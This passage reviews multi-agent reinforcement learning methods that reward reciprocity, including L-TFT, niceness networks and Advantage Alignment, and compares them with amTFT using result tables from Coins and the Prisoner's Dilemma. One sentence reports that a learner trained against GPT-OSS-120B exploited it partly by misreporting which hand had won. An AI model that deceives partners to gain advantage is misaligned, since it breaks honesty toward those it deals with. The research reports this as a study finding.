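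An agent that cannot see its partner catch a young fish has no action to score, but it can look at its own catch. Young fish that the partner takes never reach the agent's side, so a partner that takes them often will lower the agent's catch. Consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) agents judge partners by their own rewards in this way. In 22 test pairings, they kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. A poor catch could also be bad luck, so the agent can only wait until the shortfall is too large for luck to explain.

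The two methods disagree most clearly when a partner's fair choice leads to an unfair result, or the reverse. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person decides how to split money by choosing between two dice. One die usually gives an even split and the other usually gives an unfair one. If the fair die produces an unfair split, CCC counts it as a defection, while amTFT looks at which die the person chose. Human subjects relied heavily on the outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that good agents will need to consider both the choice and the outcome.

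### Testing how a partner learns

Both methods rely on policies that the judge learned before the game. Clifton and Riché consider agents that keep learning while they play, so what counts as cooperative behaviour changes from one episode to the next. Early on, even a partner that is trying to maximise the players' total reward will make many bad moves. Clifton and Riché's method, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), therefore tests whether the partner's actions look like those of an agent that is learning to cooperate.

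The judge compares two explanations of the partner's recent actions. In the cooperative explanation, the partner learns from the sum of both players' rewards, using the same algorithm as the judge. The partner chooses actions with higher estimated values more often, and the judge has to estimate how random these choices are. The other explanation is a flexible neural network that the judge trains to predict the partner's actions, whatever its motive.

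For each recent action, the judge calculates how probable it was under each explanation. It then subtracts the average log probability under the flexible explanation from the average under the cooperative one. A negative difference means that the flexible network predicts the partner better. To allow for chance, the judge draws many random samples from the recent actions, with replacement, and recalculates the difference for each sample. It rejects the cooperative explanation if the q-th quantile of these differences, averaged over recent tests, is below zero. A higher q makes the judge more tolerant, because about 95% of the differences have to be negative when q = 0.95, compared with about 55% when q = 0.55. When the judge rejects the cooperative explanation, it spends one episode trying to minimise the partner's reward.

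L-TFT again has the problem of equivalent routes because it is based on actions instead of their value to the partner. Two equally short paths to a coin may have slightly different estimated values, and when the partner's choices are nearly deterministic, the cooperative model assigns the lower-valued path a very low probability. Clifton and Riché addressed this in Coins by averaging the values of actions when those values differed by less than about 0.25. The test then cannot distinguish a harmless detour from a deviation that lowers the joint value by up to that amount.

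Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT with q = 0.95 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coins. Pairs of L-TFT agents learned to cooperate. An exploiter also learned to cooperate with L-TFT. It knew q, ran the same test on its own behaviour, and acted selfishly whenever it expected to pass. Against an ordinary selfish learner, L-TFT kept punishing, and both players earned little.

They also varied the cutoff. The table gives average rewards per step over 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the judge's reward first. Mutual cooperation is worth −1 and mutual defection −2.

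| Judge's cutoff q | With an L-TFT partner using the same q | With an exploiter that assumes q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| 0.75 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| 0.95 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

The strictest judge loses the most with an honest partner, and the most tolerant one loses the most to an exploiter that has guessed its cutoff correctly. An exploiter that expects a tolerant judge and meets a strict one does very badly. All these pairings eventually reached mutual cooperation, so the differences come from the early part of the game. When Clifton and Riché treated the choice of agent as a game between two designers, the only equilibrium was a mixture in which the first designer picks q = 0.95 with probability 0.88 and q = 0.55 otherwise. This supports the earlier suggestion that an amTFT designer could draw T at random.

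L-TFT makes strong assumptions about its partner. A partner that uses a different algorithm to learn to cooperate might fail the test even if it never exploited the agent judging it. The agents must also see each other's rewards and announce when they are punishing, so that neither mistakes a punishment for a new defection. Such announcements would prevent some of the feuds between amTFT agents.

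### Scoring harm to the judge

The judge can also score each of its partner's actions by the effect on the judge. For the stolen coin in the earlier example, this score is about 3 points of harm, whereas amTFT records a gain of 1.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained a "niceness network" to estimate this effect. The niceness of an action is

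n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here both terms predict the judge's future reward, V(s) before the partner acts and Q(s, a) once the partner's action is known. The judge adds up the partner's niceness over time, giving less weight to older actions, and does the same for its own. During training it is penalized by the squared difference between the two totals, so it learns to be about as nice as its partner. This method uses no threshold or separate punishment policy.

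Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, took the idea of a running total from amTFT. After each step, their judge updates a balance:

balance ← balance + partner's effect on the judge − judge's effect on the partner

The judge then gets a bonus for its next action, equal to the balance times that action's effect on the partner. Suppose a theft has taken the balance to −3. If the judge steals a coin back and the partner loses 3 points, the bonus is (−3) × (−3) = 9. If the judge does the partner a favour instead, the bonus is negative. Retaliation also returns the balance to zero, because the balance subtracts the judge's own effect on the partner. A total that counted only the partner's effect on the judge could keep rewarding punishment indefinitely.

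| Method | What it scores | Baseline | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | The partner's gain | The cooperative policy | Sum of debits, reset at each punishment |
| Eccles and colleagues | The effect on the judge | The partner's usual behaviour | Sum that gives less weight to older actions |
| Zhou and colleagues | The effect on the judge, minus the judge's effect on the partner | The partner's usual behaviour | Running balance that retaliation can pay off |

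Scoring the harm a partner causes addresses some of amTFT's limitations. The judge can measure what the partner has done to it without knowing the partner's rewards, although Zhou and colleagues need those rewards to measure what the judge has done to the partner. This approach also counts harm that brings the partner no benefit, which amTFT misses.

The baseline is a bigger difference than the choice between gain and harm. Neither method has a cooperative policy to compare with, so both ask whether an action was better or worse for the judge than what this partner usually does. The more often a partner steals, the less each theft counts. For the coin that is worth 1 point to the judge if the partner leaves it and −2 if the partner takes it, the scores are as follows (this calculation is not in either paper):

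| How often the partner steals in this position | Score for stealing | Score for leaving the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Never until now | −3 | 0 |
| Half the time | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 90% of the time | −0.3 | +2.7 |
| Always | 0 | +3 |

The judge records no debit for a partner that steals every time, and if that partner leaves a coin alone once, the judge counts it as a great kindness. An amTFT judge would record a debit of about 1 for each theft in every row.

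Zhou and colleagues saw something like this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agent first taught a selfish learner to cooperate. As the learner's behaviour became predictable, its measured effect on the agent shrank towards zero, the bonus faded, and the agent began to exploit the learner. The learner then defected more, which restored the bonus and restarted the cycle. Zhou and colleagues estimate the baseline from many past episodes so that a partner cannot quickly make defection look normal.

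This weakness matters less in the setting both teams built their agents for, where judge and partner learn together over many episodes and the judge mainly has to reward improvements in the partner's behaviour. amTFT is meant for a single game against a stranger. There, the judge would have no record of the partner's usual behaviour, and even if it had one, a record of consistent theft would make theft look neutral.

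The baseline does give an earlier warning. The niceness network predicted harm when the partner moved towards the judge's coin, whereas an amTFT debit stays near zero until the theft. V(s) is a prediction based on the partner's usual behaviour, so it falls when a step towards the coin makes a theft more likely. By the end of training, the network of Eccles and colleagues gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the judge's coin and almost exactly zero to everything else. The score for theft is far from −3, probably in part because the partner's approach had already lowered the prediction.

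In Coins, these agents and their selfish partners earned more together than pairs of selfish learners, but Eccles and colleagues say that amTFT did better still, with almost perfect cooperation. They think this is because switching between two sharply different policies gives a learning partner a clearer signal. Their own method scaled to more players. In two five-player games, one about cleaning a shared river and the other about not overharvesting apples, four reciprocating agents led a selfish learner to behave more cooperatively. In the river game, copies of that learner soon became selfish again when they trained without the reciprocating agents.

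Eccles and colleagues say amTFT has difficulty when nobody has an accurate model of the game to simulate, when several policies maximise the total reward, or when cooperation is a matter of degree. The river game has the second problem, since some players must clean while others eat, and nothing determines who does which. Their own method requires both players to have the same actions and payoffs, because the judge scores itself by applying a network trained on its partner's actions to its own actions. Like a learned Q_CC, the network is unreliable for actions that the partner rarely takes.

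Zhou and colleagues report that two of their agents earned about 8 points per 32-step episode of Coins, compared with about 2 for a version of LOLA that has to model its partner. They also mention later work that found agents can influence their partners in Coins without remembering the past, because the current board often shows what happened earlier. If so, success in some versions of Coins is weak evidence that an agent's memory helps it.

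### Building reciprocity in during training

Recent work has moved the accounting out of the game and into training. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, change the signal from which an agent learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage A1 with

A1(now) + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past A1) × A2(now)

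where A2 is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. If things have gone well for the agent lately, the sum is positive, and the term favours actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the partner. Zhou and colleagues multiply the same two things, a record of past treatment and a present effect on the partner, but they add the result to the agent's reward.

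The derivation assumes that the partner chooses actions according to how valuable they are to it. An agent can then change the partner's behaviour by changing those values, and the added term estimates how to do so. Duque and colleagues show that LOLA contains a similar product of advantages.

The sum of past A1 is a less precise record than amTFT's running total, because each A1 depends on what both players did. A blunder by the agent lowers the sum just as a theft by the partner does, and the term then pushes the agent to act against a partner that did nothing wrong. These errors may average out during training, but in a single game, an amTFT agent that used this sum to judge its partner would punish the partner for the agent's own mistakes.

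After training, the agent no longer computes advantages and acts from a policy with memory. Duque and colleagues found that this policy closely resembled tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a small version of Coins, their agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and defectors could not exploit them. The agents also did well in a seven-player harvesting game with partial views of the screen, where five copies faced two exploiters. They averaged 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best established method, although the 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs.

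Duque and colleagues prove that the added term vanishes when both players are at a Nash equilibrium, which they present as a sign of stability. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term doesn't help a training run that settles there to leave.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models. In one of the paper's games, Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide a set of coins. In each round, a private draw decides which player values each coin at 10 points and which at 1. The players send one message each and then state how many coins they want. Their combined score is highest when they are honest and give every coin to the player who values it more. With ordinary reinforcement learning, every model tested learned to ask for all the coins.

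The average rewards in Piche and colleagues are enough to calculate the three measures used for amTFT, which the paper does not report:

| Strategy in Trust-and-Split | Score with itself | Safety | Partner's incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the total reward | 49.9 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | −1.3 | 7.1 |

Two selfish agents earned 27.5 each. By these measures, Advantage Alignment did what amTFT is meant to do. It kept most of the benefit of cooperation, lost little to defectors and made cooperation worthwhile. But it was not entirely fair. With a partner trained to cooperate, it earned 44.9 and the partner earned 37.1.

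Piche and colleagues also repeated the test that amTFT passed in Coins and failed in Pong, in which a new selfish learner trains against a frozen agent. The learner came to cooperate with the Advantage Alignment agent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort, it learned to take more than its share, sometimes by misreporting which hand had won. Instructing a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the harder games.

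The results depend on training going well. Two of eight runs ended in greedy behaviour, and when Piche and colleagues tried a model from another family with the same settings, all three runs broke down. Training also requires the other agent's advantages, and therefore its rewards, though the finished agent doesn't need them. A designer who wants to know why such an agent stopped cooperating with its partner has no running total to inspect, whereas with amTFT the designer can see which actions raised W and by how much.

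With more than two players, the agent also has to work out whom to blame. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for larger groups, in which the agent multiplies the sum of its own past advantages by each other player's current advantage. Because that sum is the same for every other player, if one of three investors has harmed the agent, the formula pushes it to act against the other two just as strongly. Morri and colleagues limit their own method to two players because a defection then has only one possible source and the punishment only one target. An amTFT judge could calculate a separate debit for each player's action, but switching to π^D would still hurt any player within reach, not only the defector.
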